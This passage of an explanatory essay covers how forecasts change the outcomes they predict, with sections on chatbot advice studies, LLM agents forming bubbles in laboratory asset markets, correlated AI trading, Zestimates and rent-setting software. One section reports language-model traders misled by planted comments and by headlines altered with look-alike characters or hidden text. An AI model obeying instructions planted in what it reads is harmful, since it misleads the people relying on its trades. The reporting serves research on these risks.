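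These figures measure the effect of a position, not of a forecast. If a search engine ranks results by their predicted share of clicks, k depends on how close the predictions are. Suppose the top result has a forecast of 40% and the next has 39%. Lowering the top forecast by 2 points swaps the two results, and the former top result loses 19 percentage points of click share, so k is about 9.5. If the next forecast is only 20%, the same reduction doesn't change the order, so k is zero. A single k for a search engine would have to average over many such cases.

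### Estimating k from successive models

A firm that retrains regularly may be able to estimate k from its own records. Hardt's method needs three successive models. Suppose a platform's forecasts of watching time for a video were 40, 60 and 70 seconds. Each new forecast equals the outcome under the last one, so

60 = s + 40k

70 = s + 60k

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes s:

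k = (70 − 60) / (60 − 40) = 0.5

Then s = 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40, and the fixed point is 40 / (1 − 0.5) = 80. The platform can publish a forecast of 80 directly instead of approaching it through repeated retraining. The same calculation gives k even when k is above 1 and retraining would never converge.

With many videos, Hardt multiplies each video's second change in forecast by its first, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared first changes. This gives more weight to videos whose forecasts changed more. If the platform trains with a penalty δ, it also multiplies the result by 1 + δ. If k differs between videos, the platform can calculate it separately for each video whose forecast changed.

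The method fails if s changes between rounds, because subtracting the equations no longer removes it. Suppose the true k is 0.5, but a school holiday raises s from 40 to 50 before the last round. The forecasts are 40, 60 and 80, and the formula gives a k of 1. The platform would expect its forecasts to grow without limit, although they would settle at 100 if s stayed at 50. If s had fallen to 30 instead, the forecasts would be 40, 60 and 60, and the platform would find no feedback.

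The closer the forecasts are to settling, the more a small change in s distorts the estimate of k. Suppose the last two forecasts were 77.5 and 78.75. If s is one second higher than it would otherwise have been, the formula gives a k of 1.3 instead of 0.5, because it divides that extra second by a difference of only 1.25.

A growing audience can also distort the estimate. If more viewers start following recommendations and k rises from 0.5 to 0.55 before the last round, the forecasts are 40, 60 and 73. The formula then gives 0.65, higher than k in either round.

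Randomisation solves this problem. The platform can show a high forecast to one random group of viewers and a low forecast to another during the same week, as in the earlier coin example. The holiday then affects both groups equally, and the estimate of k is sound as long as the groups do not influence each other.

### Errors that carry over between rounds

Even without drift, feedback carries each round's chance errors into later rounds. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) work out how this affects confidence intervals.

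An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for the latest sampling error. Suppose that, in the simple equation, the sampling error is equally large in every round and the platform has retrained many times. A standard 95% interval around the latest forecast then contains the fixed point about 91% of the time if k is 0.5, but only 61% of the time if k is 0.9. The interval still covers the best forecast on the latest data 95% of the time, but the platform may mistake that forecast for the fixed point.

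Gao and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, on a simulation based on a study of a school programme, and on a language-model routing system whose choices determined which responses it later learned from. Conventional intervals often did not contain the stable model, and repeated retraining alone did not fix this.

Their intervals include the inherited error. They calculate this error by deliberately varying the deployed model and estimating how the probability of different data changes. Their results apply after a fixed number of rounds, provided each round has enough data, which suits a government that can change a policy only a few times. But the method assumes that the data depend only on the current model, so drift from outside causes can still make its results inaccurate.

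### How people respond to chatbots

Researchers can learn how people respond to a chatbot by asking them whether they followed its advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises two relevant studies. Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with it. Landes and colleagues varied the reasons an AI system gave for its moral advice and found that people were unlikely to adopt badly justified advice.

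*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI system, or to no AI system. Participants with an AI system had 12 conversations with it about personal problems and reported in surveys the actions they took on its advice. This design can show whether an AI system's manner affects how often people act on its advice.

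People can follow advice at a high rate even when it has little effect on their decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor may already have decided to go. If 70% of people see a doctor after a chatbot recommends it, but 60% of similar people go without any advice, the chatbot has changed the decision of only one person in ten.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that randomised patients' access to a chatbot and measured their medical care. In the months afterwards, the rate of diagnostic testing was still 1.6 percentage points higher among patients given access, but an initial drop in prescribing faded. These patients were also less satisfied overall and less inclined to follow medical advice. The paper attributes the direction of the changes in care to the caution that developers train into chatbots.

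The main results compare all patients who had access to the chatbot with all those who did not, whether or not they used it. If access raises testing by 2 points overall, but only half of the patients with access use the chatbot, the effect on users is 4 points. The 4-point figure measures how people respond to the chatbot, while the 2-point figure also depends on how many people use it.

Another experiment paid people to stop using ChatGPT. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) studied 625 active American users over two weeks. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depended on it most may not have joined. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, yet giving it up made them less lonely and more sociable. The experiment measures the effect of using ChatGPT at all. To estimate k, researchers would need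 to change its answers and measure how people's behaviour changed.

### What happens when ChatGPT stops working

*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) examines small investors' trading in five-minute intervals. During ChatGPT outages, which cut off all users at once, their trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. That is about four fewer trades per stock in each interval, compared with an average of 65.2.

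Major news could affect trading and also overload ChatGPT, which would make an outage's effect on trading look larger than it was. The result in He's paper held after excluding days with company news, inflation figures or US central bank meetings. It also held after excluding outages shorter than 30 minutes. A placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, found no significant effect.

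Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) also found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that trading volume fell during outages. The fall was larger for companies with news just before or during the outage, and for companies with more shares held by institutions that trade frequently. Prices also varied less, which the researchers interpret as a sign that fewer informed investors were trading.

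Lower trading volume during outages shows that investors rely on ChatGPT, but not whether its answers make them buy or sell. An outage that stops equal numbers of buyers and sellers lowers volume without changing the balance between them. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes evidence about the direction of trades. Soon after ChatGPT's release, small investors' trades began to follow a measure of sentiment that researchers had produced with AI, but they stopped following it during outages.

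Outages can also show whether AI helps its users. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimated that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 3% to 5% higher per year than other funds. It used outages as a further test. Higher returns do not imply a large k, because a fund can profit from a better forecast without moving the price much.

Outages may understate how much people rely on AI, because users can wait out a short one or switch to another chatbot. During Italy's longer ban on ChatGPT, some users could still reach it through virtual private networks, which make a computer appear to be in another country. *Beyond Code* (2025), which studied the ban's effect on software development, explains that this makes the measured effect too small. If losing access reduces output by 10% but three in ten users get around the ban, the measured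 reduction is 7%.

The effect of an AI system can also differ between similar activities, so an estimate from one site may be a poor guide to another. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared discussion groups whose questions a chatbot could answer with control groups. After ChatGPT's launch, posts in the first set rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the controls (95% interval about −3.4% to +14.5%). An earlier study reported a 25% fall on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

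### From one person to a whole population

Changing the advice for a few people can have a very different effect from giving everyone the same advice. Using the earlier road formula, suppose road A carries 600 cars and takes 32 minutes, while road B carries 400 and takes 28. If an app tells one driver on A to switch to B, she saves about 4 minutes. If all 600 are told to switch and do so, B takes 40 minutes and each of them loses 8. A trial with one driver at a time would correctly show that drivers follow the advice, but its results would wrongly suggest that the advice saves time when everyone gets it.

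*Directional AI Advice* considers the possibility that when many of a doctor's patients use chatbots, the doctor starts to treat the other patients differently too. An experiment that compares chatbot users with non-users under the same doctor would then understate the chatbot's total effect, because the non-users' treatment would also have changed. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole clinics, towns or markets to different advice.

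The population effect also depends on how many people use the advice. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors by the financial website Investing.com. Of those investors, 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions, and 22% used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. A brief search found no comparable 2026 figures for medical or purchasing advice.

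Surveys measure how many people use AI, but its effect on prices depends on how much money those people trade. If the 62% of respondents who use AI account for only 10% of trading, AI advice reaches 10% of the market, and that 10% includes trades by people who ask for advice and then ignore it.

Advice has a larger combined effect when the answers are alike. Kohli reports that one provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Different providers' models may also give similar answers. He estimates the number of independent decision-makers that would produce the same variation in total demand as a very large group of AI-advised investors:

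effective number = 1 / {(1 − h) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × H]}

H, the sum of the providers' squared market shares, is 0.66. The share of variation common to all the models, ρ (rho), is 0.48, and the share of variation in advice that reflects the individual client, h, is 0.4. With these values, the result is about 2.0, regardless of how many investors use the models. Spreading users evenly across a very large number of providers would raise it only to 3.5, because the models would still tend to give similar advice.

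This estimate depends heavily on h, which measures how much each client's circumstances affect the advice. If h were 0.1, the effective number would be about 1.3, and if it were 0.8, about 6. Suppose, for simplicity, that investors do not affect one another and that a follower's demand changes by half a unit for each unit of change in the forecast. If followers account for 10% of trading and 80% of that trading uses one provider, then k for the effect of that provider's forecast on total demand is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.04. If every provider's forecast changes by the same amount, k is 0.05.

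### What nobody has yet measured

No one appears to have published an estimate of k for the forecasts of a widely used AI assistant. Outage studies compare having the assistant with not having it, and trials of chatbot access do the same for individuals. Neither shows how far a price or a hospital's waiting time would move if the assistant's forecast rose by 10%. A company could find out by varying its forecasts at random between towns, but it would have to give some people forecasts it believed were less accurate.

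Researchers also have not directly measured how similar the answers are when real users ask about the same share, product or illness in the same week. Tests that send identical questions to several models leave out users' wording, personal details and earlier conversations. These differences between users could make the advice less uniform, or they could have little effect on the final recommendation.

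Researchers also don't know what share of spending and medical decisions people would have made differently without AI. An AI company can see the conversation but usually not the later purchase or treatment, which a bank, shop or hospital records without seeing the conversation. Linking the two sets of records would help but would raise serious privacy problems. Researchers would also have to repeat the measurements, since people who lose money on a forecast may be less likely to follow the next one.

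## AI forecasts in asset markets

A share is worth more today if people expect its price to be higher tomorrow, so a price forecast that many investors follow helps set the price. Nobody has measured k for AI forecasts in a real stock market, but in a laboratory market the experimenters choose its value.

### A market with a known k

Cars Hommes and other economists published an experiment of this kind in 2008. Six people each advised an imaginary pension fund, which could hold cash or a risky asset. Cash paid 5% interest per period, and the asset paid an average dividend of 3. In each of 50 periods, the advisers forecast the asset's next price. A higher forecast led the fund to buy more, and a computer set the current price:

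price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to language models. The formula sets the asset's price so that investors expect to earn the same return as on cash. If cash earns 5% and investors expect to collect a dividend of 3 and sell at 100 next period, they pay 98.1 today, which would grow to 103 at 5%.

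Here s is 3 / 1.05, or about 2.86, and k is 1 / 1.05, or about 0.95. The forecast that matches its own effects is 60, which economists call the fundamental value. At that price, a dividend of 3 is a return of 5%. The advisers knew the dividend and the interest rate, so they could calculate this value, but they did not know the price formula.

Because k is just below 1, errors shrink slowly. If everyone forecasts the last price they saw, the gap between the price and 60 shrinks by about 5% per period and takes 14 periods to halve.

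Following a trend can overwhelm this weak correction. The advisers forecast the next period's price but know prices only up to the previous period, so an adviser that expects a trend to continue adds twice the last change to the last known price. Suppose the price has risen from 60 to 61 and all six advisers forecast 63. The price becomes 62.9, and if they keep using the same rule, it then rises to 66.3, 72.4, 83.6, 103.8 and 140.1. If they all add the same multiple of the last change, the price returns to 60 only when that multiple is below 1.05.

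The payments do not discourage this. An adviser earns 1,300 per period minus an amount that grows with the square of the forecast error, and earns nothing if the error exceeds 7. Suppose five advisers keep forecasting 80 and the sixth keeps forecasting 60. The price stays at 75.9, so the five earn about 850 each and the sixth earns nothing, even though it valued the asset correctly.

Because each forecast is about a later price, every forecast can also come true along a rising path. If everyone expects a price of 165 next period, the formula gives a price of 160 now. The forecast of 165 comes true if everyone then expects 170.25, and so on, with the price's excess over 60 growing by 5% per period. Economists call this a rational bubble. It cannot last in the experiment because the computer rejects forecasts above 1,000. If the excess grows by more than 5% per period, some forecasts must have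 been wrong.

### Markets where a high forecast lowers the price

In some markets, k is negative. Farmers who expect a high price for a crop plant more of it, and the larger harvest lowers the price. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, compared the two kinds of market using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. Apart from small random changes, the price rules were:

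positive feedback: price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

negative feedback: price = (123 − average forecast) / 1.05

In this experiment, the agents forecast a price that their own forecasts then determined. Both markets have a fixed point of 60, but k is 0.95 in the positive-feedback market and −0.95 in the negative-feedback market. If every agent forecast the last price, both markets would approach 60 equally slowly, with 61% of the initial error left after ten periods. In earlier experiments with people, however, prices in the negative-feedback market usually reached 60 within ten periods, while prices in the positive-feedback market often kept fluctuating.

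Partial updating can explain the difference, as it did for the country road. If forecasters move halfway from their last forecast to the last price, each round removes about 98% of the error in the negative-feedback market but only about 2% in the positive-feedback one. Trend-following also fails quickly under negative feedback, because forecasts above 60 push the price below 60.

In the negative-feedback market, prices settled in 10 to 15 periods with GPT-4 and in about 25 with GPT-3.5. With positive feedback, GPT-4's prices quickly settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5's swung widely and slowly and did not settle. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also estimated how strongly the forecasters followed trends. With positive feedback, people added an average of 0.67 times the last price change to their forecasts. This is below the limit of 1.05 and consistent with prices that swung but did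 not diverge. GPT-4 was close to the human figure and GPT-3.5 was above it. With negative feedback, neither people nor models clearly followed trends.

These results depended on the set-up. The researchers told the models which kind of market they were in, and GPT-4 did not settle in either market when it could reread only its most recent answer. Chance also affected the results. One GPT-3.5 bubble stopped growing when an agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, although it predicted a further price rise in its written explanation.

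### Fifteen language models

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models in the market from the 2008 experiment, first with six copies of the same model in each market. They counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. The table compares eight sets of forecasters, including the people from that experiment. OLMO-Think comes from the research institute Ai2, the Qwen models from Alibaba, Gemini from Google and the others from OpenAI.

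| Forecasters | Markets | Share with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
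| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | – | – |

The other eight models in the study never formed a bubble. One of them, Gemini-2.5-Flash, stayed at 60, and GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at or near 60. The rest made systematic errors. GPT-4o Mini, for example, priced the asset 26% too high on average.

The human figure of 83% means five markets out of six. With so few markets, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%, so the experiment does not show that models such as Qwen3-14B are more prone to bubbles than people are. The human bubbles did take more than twice as long to peak as Qwen3-14B's, though, and then collapsed faster.

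Most of these were not rational bubbles. The excess over 60 grew significantly faster than 5% per period in all of the o3-mini bubbles, 95% of the Qwen3-14B bubbles and 80% of the human ones, but in only 17% of the o3 bubbles.

More capable models did not always produce steadier prices. Saxena and colleagues suggest that a model can form a bubble only if it is able to extrapolate an accelerating trend and forecasts aggressively. The most capable models avoided bubbles by calculating the fundamental value and forecasting that. Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning, so its reasoning was part of the cause.

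### Different models in one market

Real investors use different models, so Saxena and colleagues also ran 50 markets with one agent from each of six models. On their own, two of these models always formed bubbles and the other four never did. The mixed markets formed bubbles in about half of runs, even though the runs differed only by chance variation in the models' answers. In 12% of runs, a bubble formed only after the first 25 periods had been fairly calm.

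Two bubble-forming agents could not have produced such high prices alone. If GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen above about 655, even if the other four had forecast the limit of 1,000. The actual peaks were well above 655, so these two models must have raised their forecasts along with the others.

To see how they did so, the researchers put each of the two into a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both started at 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini switched gradually, and the price took longer to peak than in a market of six Qwens (9.2 periods against 6.6). Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict what the other agents would forecast. It did this best, earning an average of 536 per period compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini, but it made the price less stable, with faster rises and falls than in markets of six Qwens.

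Gemini-3-Flash may have had an unfair advantage. It sometimes referred to the price formula, which the researchers had not given it, and it could identify the 2008 experiment when asked. Several other large models also identified the experiment or its main result. None of them could report how high the human bubbles had gone, and Qwen3-14B, whose results were the most like people's, showed no familiarity with the experiment.

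The finding that outcomes vary from run to run comes from one combination of models. Markets with five Qwens and one other model formed bubbles every time. An older experiment, *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), provides some support. Models placed buy and sell orders for a share with a fundamental value of 14, and one of the three runs that mixed six models formed a bubble. In single-model markets, the price was typically within about 5 of the fundamental value even for the least accurate model, whereas the average price in human markets was typically about 21 away. These traders knew they would receive 14 for each share at the end, while the asset in the 2008 market has no final payment to anchor its price.

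### Good and bad information shared by all traders

Traders' mistakes mostly cancel when they are unrelated, because one trader buys too much while another sells too much, but adding more traders does not help if they all make the same mistake. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measures how much language models behave alike in this way.

They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in recent price trends, analysts' opinions and how far the price was from the share's fair value. For each model, they estimated how strongly its trades responded to the gap between price and fair value, and subtracted that response. The remainder includes reactions to trends and opinions, so it is not all error, but none of it systematically moves the price towards fair value. For a group of N models, the variance of the average remainder is

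variance = ρ × σ² + (1 − ρ) × σ² / N

where σ² is the variance for a single model and ρ is the average correlation between models. The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first stays the same. Ross and colleagues found a σ² of 0.021 and a lower limit of 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. Ten models would have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent.

Remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs of more capable models, and having the same developer made no significant difference. Using models from several companies might therefore do little to reduce the common part. But the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so they provide weaker evidence for a link with capability than 21 independent observations would.

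Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The share's fair value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Every language model received an estimate of the fair value, and the price rose or fell with the balance of orders. The price stayed closer to the fair value when more of the traders were language models. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between the price and the fair value was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded most aggressively on the gap, did best. Similar behaviour helped here because all the traders were pushing the price towards the fair value.

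In the next test, every trader read eight comments per round claiming that the fair-value estimate was 25% to 30% too high. If the true value is 120 and the price is 100, a trader should buy, but one who believes the comments and cuts the estimate by a quarter values the share at 90 and sells. When only language models traded, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as when only noise traders did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. When the eight comments were mixed and harmless, all three models traded in the right direction every time.

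This was a severe test because the comments all agreed, never stopped, and told the traders to use the lower value. The result therefore partly measures how readily a model follows instructions in what it reads. Subtler changes can also mislead trading systems. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes an experiment at the University of Liechtenstein with ten trading models that read financial news. Researchers replaced letters in headlines with near-identical characters or added hidden text, and the changes fooled every model. In the worst case, tampering with news about one share on one day cut a model's total return over 14 months by about 18 percentage points.

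The two main studies got different results, but their traders were responding to different things. In the study by Ross and colleagues, language models kept the price close to its fair value. They were given an estimate of that value that did not depend on the price, so acting on it corrected mispricing. In *Machine Spirits*, language models often drove the price to many times its fair value. The trend-followers among them were responding to earlier price changes, which their own forecasts had helped to cause. With false comments, traders still respond to a value from outside the market, but that value is wrong, and the price follows it.

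The studies also seem to differ on diversity. Ross and colleagues warn about models that behave alike, while the mixed markets in *Machine Spirits* were the hardest to predict. Using identical models made the result repeatable, but not always good. Six copies of Gemini-3-Flash always kept the price at 60, while six copies of Qwen3-14B always produced a bubble. Adding a different model helps only if its forecasts offset the others' errors, and both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash stopped offsetting them once the trend was strong enough.

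### Trading signals that lose their value

A forecast that prices will rise is self-fulfilling while a bubble grows, but many other market forecasts are self-defeating. For example, investors who act on a trading signal, a pattern that predicts which shares will rise or fall, use up the profit it predicts.

Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth $110 next month. If nobody acts on this, the gain is $10. Now suppose that for each dollar of forecast gain, investors buy enough to raise today's price by 50 cents:

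gain = 10 − 0.5 × forecast gain

If the forecast is $10, the gain is only $5. The correct forecast is 10 / 1.5, or about $6.67. If four times as many investors follow the signal, k goes from −0.5 to −2 and the correct forecast falls to $3.33. If a fund then kept retraining on the latest gains, its forecasts would swing more and more widely. The signal has become less profitable because today's price already reflects more of next month's value, so the price is more accurate.

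Pairs trading is an example from before the current AI boom. Traders look for two shares whose prices normally move together, and when the prices diverge, they buy the cheaper one and bet against the other. Systematically Biased's blog post *Computers, AI, and Return Predictability* describes a well-known academic study that found this profitable in American data up to 2002, and later studies that found a sharp fall in profits. The timing suggests that profits may have fallen because more traders used the strategy, but other causes are possible.

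Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, argue that AI makes signals wear out faster. "Alpha" is the return a fund earns beyond what its risks would explain. They calculate a signal's half-life, the time it takes to lose half of its alpha, as

half-life = 0.693 / (θ + δ)

where θ is the monthly rate at which the signal would fade anyway and δ is the extra decay caused by AI trading. With their θ of 0.012, the half-life without AI is about 58 months. They assume that 70% of institutions use AI and that the correlation between the systems' signals is 0.6, and obtain a half-life of 18 months. This implies a δ of about 0.027, so AI trading would cause more than two-thirds of the decay. A model retrained on the resulting prices would find the signal at less than a third of its original strength.

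The 18-month figure is therefore a result of the model's assumptions, not a measurement. The same is true of the paper's most striking figure, a 42% rise in the similarity of institutions' portfolios between 2013 and 2024. Large American investment managers have to report their shareholdings every quarter, and these reports contain 99.5 million entries for the period. Meng and Chen generated artificial portfolios with similar statistical properties and calculated the 42% from those, not from the reported portfolios. The Bloomberg article in The Straits Times presents the growing similarity as a finding about funds' actual holdings.

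Meng and Chen's fund returns are simulated too. In the simulation, the typical quantitative fund's alpha falls from 3.6% to 1.0% a year, but Meng and Chen set the simulation to match a shortening of signal lifetimes from about 60 months to 18, so its agreement with their model is not independent evidence. They did count mentions of AI in real documents. AI-related terms became more than 50 times as frequent in institutions' annual reports between 2013 and 2024, and all of the 50 largest institutions now mention AI, up from about a quarter in 2016. An institution can mention AI without trading on it, so these counts are a poor guide to how similar institutions' trades have become.

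### Evidence from real funds

Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) studied real hedge funds in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* and found that those using AI outperformed the others in the early years, but that this advantage later shrank, even for the first adopters. The returns of the AI funds also moved together less than those of other hedge funds, the opposite of what Meng and Chen's simulation predicts.

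The fading advantage could have causes other than crowded signals. *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of this research, points out that most investment strategies lose value with time and as more money goes into them. The researchers counted a fund as AI-driven if its strategy description mentioned AI techniques, so they may have missed funds that use AI without saying so. Returns that move separately in ordinary months could still fall together in a crisis.

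Signals from machine learning also seem to have kept some of their value. *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance* (2026) used a neural network to produce trading signals from public information and measured how closely American mutual funds' trades matched them. The tenth of funds that matched most closely outperformed the tenth that matched least by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjusting for risk. Funds increasingly traded this way over the period. This result counts against the claim that widespread use has already removed the profit, but it is consistent with the decay, because a signal can lose some of its value and still be worth following.

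None of these studies measures whether language models' forecasts move prices, and neither do the studies of ChatGPT outages.

### What financial authorities warn about

Kohli reports that the Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund, the Financial Stability Board and the international association of securities regulators have identified herding or dependence on a few AI providers as possible threats to financial stability. Ross and colleagues cite a similar concern in a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, that institutions using similar models may behave more alike and become harder to supervise. According to the Straits Times article, none of the recent studies it covers proves that AI will make markets more fragile, and investors crowded into the same American shares long before they used AI.

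Most of this research relies on simulations, which is a fair objection to it. A simulated market with six forecasters and one asset has no banks, no borrowed money and no traders who profit by betting against a bubble. The models' developers have also released stronger ones since. But the simulations show that instability is possible without any outside shock, and automatic trading has already amplified falls in real markets. In October 1987, investors had $60 billion to $90 billion under "portfolio insurance", formulas that sold shares as prices fell, and those sales pushed prices down further. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, one large sell order set off a chain of automatic trades that briefly wiped out about $1 trillion in market value.

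Both episodes involved simple rules rather than forecasts by language models, and Kohli's simulation suggests that such rules may also be the main danger in AI-managed portfolios. It simulates millions of clients whose AI advisers rely on a few underlying models. When those models produce similar forecasts, the advisers mostly move money from one share to another, which crowds particular shares but does not make everyone sell at once. Automatic risk checks cause the market-wide selling. One check sells half of a client's investments after the portfolio has lost 15%. If many clients reach that loss on the same day, their sales lower prices and push other clients' losses to 15% too.

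In the simulation, the worst market falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with these continuous checks as with a traditional automated adviser that held the same opinions but reviewed each client monthly. Kohli estimates that AI advisers managing 10% of the market would have deepened the crash of 2020 by about 8.6 percentage points. Spreading clients evenly across AI providers made almost no difference to the selling. Giving clients different thresholds, spreading their trades over several days and limiting how much the advisers could trade at once reduced the selling by 63%, at no measurable cost to the clients.

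## Automated house valuations and recommended rents

Economists know k for share prices only in laboratory markets, but they have measured much of the corresponding feedback loop for house prices. Zillow, an American property website, publishes an automatic valuation called a Zestimate for about 104 million homes. Sellers can consult it before choosing an asking price, and buyers see it just below that price on the listing page. Zillow uses asking prices and sale prices to value similar homes, so each Zestimate can influence the data used to calculate later ones.

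### How sellers and buyers respond to a Zestimate

Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, tracked the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh for two years. A good location raises both Zestimates and prices, so simply comparing the two would not show whether Zestimates affect prices. They therefore used three dates in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm. If an update gave more weight to a second bathroom, for example, homes with two bathrooms would suddenly have higher Zestimates, although the homes had not changed. If their sellers then started asking for more, the Zestimate would be the likely cause, unless people began to value second bathrooms more at the same time.

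A Zestimate that was 1% higher before listing raised the asking price by 0.73%. The effect was 0.58% among homes listed within about a month of an update.

Buyers responded much less. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.08%. This figure comes from only 1,059 sales and is less certain. When the researchers left out the June update, it fell to 0.05% and was no longer statistically significant. When they included Zestimates recorded up to five days after listing instead of three, it rose to 0.18%.

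### Whether an error in the Zestimate fades

Fu and colleagues then simulated 10,000 similar homes whose Zestimates suddenly became 20% too high on average. Asking prices jumped and sale prices rose a little, but both returned to normal after about 60 weeks. The researchers explain that a change at each step causes a smaller change at the next, so the error shrinks every time it passes from estimate to price and back.

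However, sale prices in the simulation respond to the Zestimate but not to the asking price. In the simulation, a Zestimate that is 10% too high raises the asking price by 7.3%, which pushes the updated Zestimate to 14.1% above its correct level. The sale price then rises by 0.081 × 14.1, or 1.1%, so k is about 0.11. But in the real data, homes with a 1% higher asking price sold for 0.94% more. Including this link adds 6.9 percentage points to the increase in the sale price and raises k to about 0.8.

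The true k is probably between these two values. Part of the 0.94 reflects things the seller knows about the home but Zillow doesn't, such as a recent renovation. A seller who asks for more only because of a mistaken Zestimate would probably get less of the increase. Both values of k also assume that all the Zestimates in an area are wrong in the same direction. An error in one home's Zestimate has much less effect, because Zillow may average the prices of hundreds of comparable homes.

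Even with a k of 0.8, the error fades. Suppose a home would sell for $400,000 if its Zestimate were correct, so that s is $80,000. If the Zestimate is $440,000, the home sells for 80,000 + 0.8 × 440,000, or $432,000. If Zillow bases its next estimate for a similar home on that sale, that home sells for $425,600. Homes in Boston and Pittsburgh took an average of about ten weeks to go from listing to closing. If each round took that long, the error would halve in about seven months.

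In this example, the first Zestimate was $40,000 too high but missed the sale price by only $8,000. A company that judged its valuations by sale prices would therefore think them five times as accurate as they were. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) analyses this danger in a theoretical model, in which the algorithm's estimate of its own error is too low, sellers rely on it too much, and sale prices can stop reflecting what buyers want. In the equation, more trust means a larger k and a smaller s. If k reached 1, any valuation would confirm itself, like the uneven patrol records in the policing example.

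Fu and colleagues looked for lasting errors in real prices after the United States declared a national emergency over Covid-19 in March 2020. They compared postal districts where buyers paid unexpectedly high prices relative to asking prices with districts where buyers paid unexpectedly low ones. From May to August, asking prices were 4% to 5% higher in the first group. From September the gap was 2% to 3% and no longer statistically significant, and by the end of the year the gap in sale prices had disappeared.

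The Zestimates themselves give weaker evidence of fading. In November and December, Zestimates for homes about to go on sale were still about 4% higher in the first group, although the margin of error included no difference. The study is therefore evidence against runaway house prices, but it does not establish how quickly errors disappear. It covers only three cities, and it can't show whether a high Zestimate leads people to sell.

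### How software recommends rents

Landlords receive more direct price advice. RealPage is the largest American provider of software that recommends rents for blocks of flats. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the government's settlement with RealPage, describes the company's newest product, AI Revenue Management, which uses three models. One predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for a flat. The other two predict whether an existing tenant will renew, one before the landlord has approved a new rent and one after. The software combines these predictions with other information to estimate supply and demand at the building, and then recommends a rent.

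The landlord can accept, change or reject the recommendation, or set the software to accept recommendations automatically within chosen limits. A brief search found no verified figure for how often landlords accept. The rate matters because k grows in proportion to it, just as a traffic forecast's k grows with the share of drivers who follow the forecast.

RealPage collected applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy figures from the programs landlords use to manage their buildings. It trained its models on these records, and the software also used competitors' confidential records directly when it calculated a rent. Direct use is faster, because a new lease can affect a competitor's recommended rent without any retraining.

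The government also alleged that the software calculated a normal range from competitors' rents and sometimes recommended more than the top of the range, but never less than the bottom. Suppose the range is $1,400 to $1,700, and the software would otherwise recommend $1,300 for one flat and $1,800 for another. The floor raises the first recommendation to $1,400, so the average rises from $1,550 to $1,600. If landlords charge these rents, the next range may be higher too.

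### Feedback without coordination, and coordination without feedback

A data loop can raise rents even if only one landlord uses the software. Suppose the software estimates that a flat will rent for $1,600 when similar flats rent for $1,500. The landlord advertises it at that rent, and a tenant who needs a home quickly accepts. The signed lease then makes the estimate look correct.

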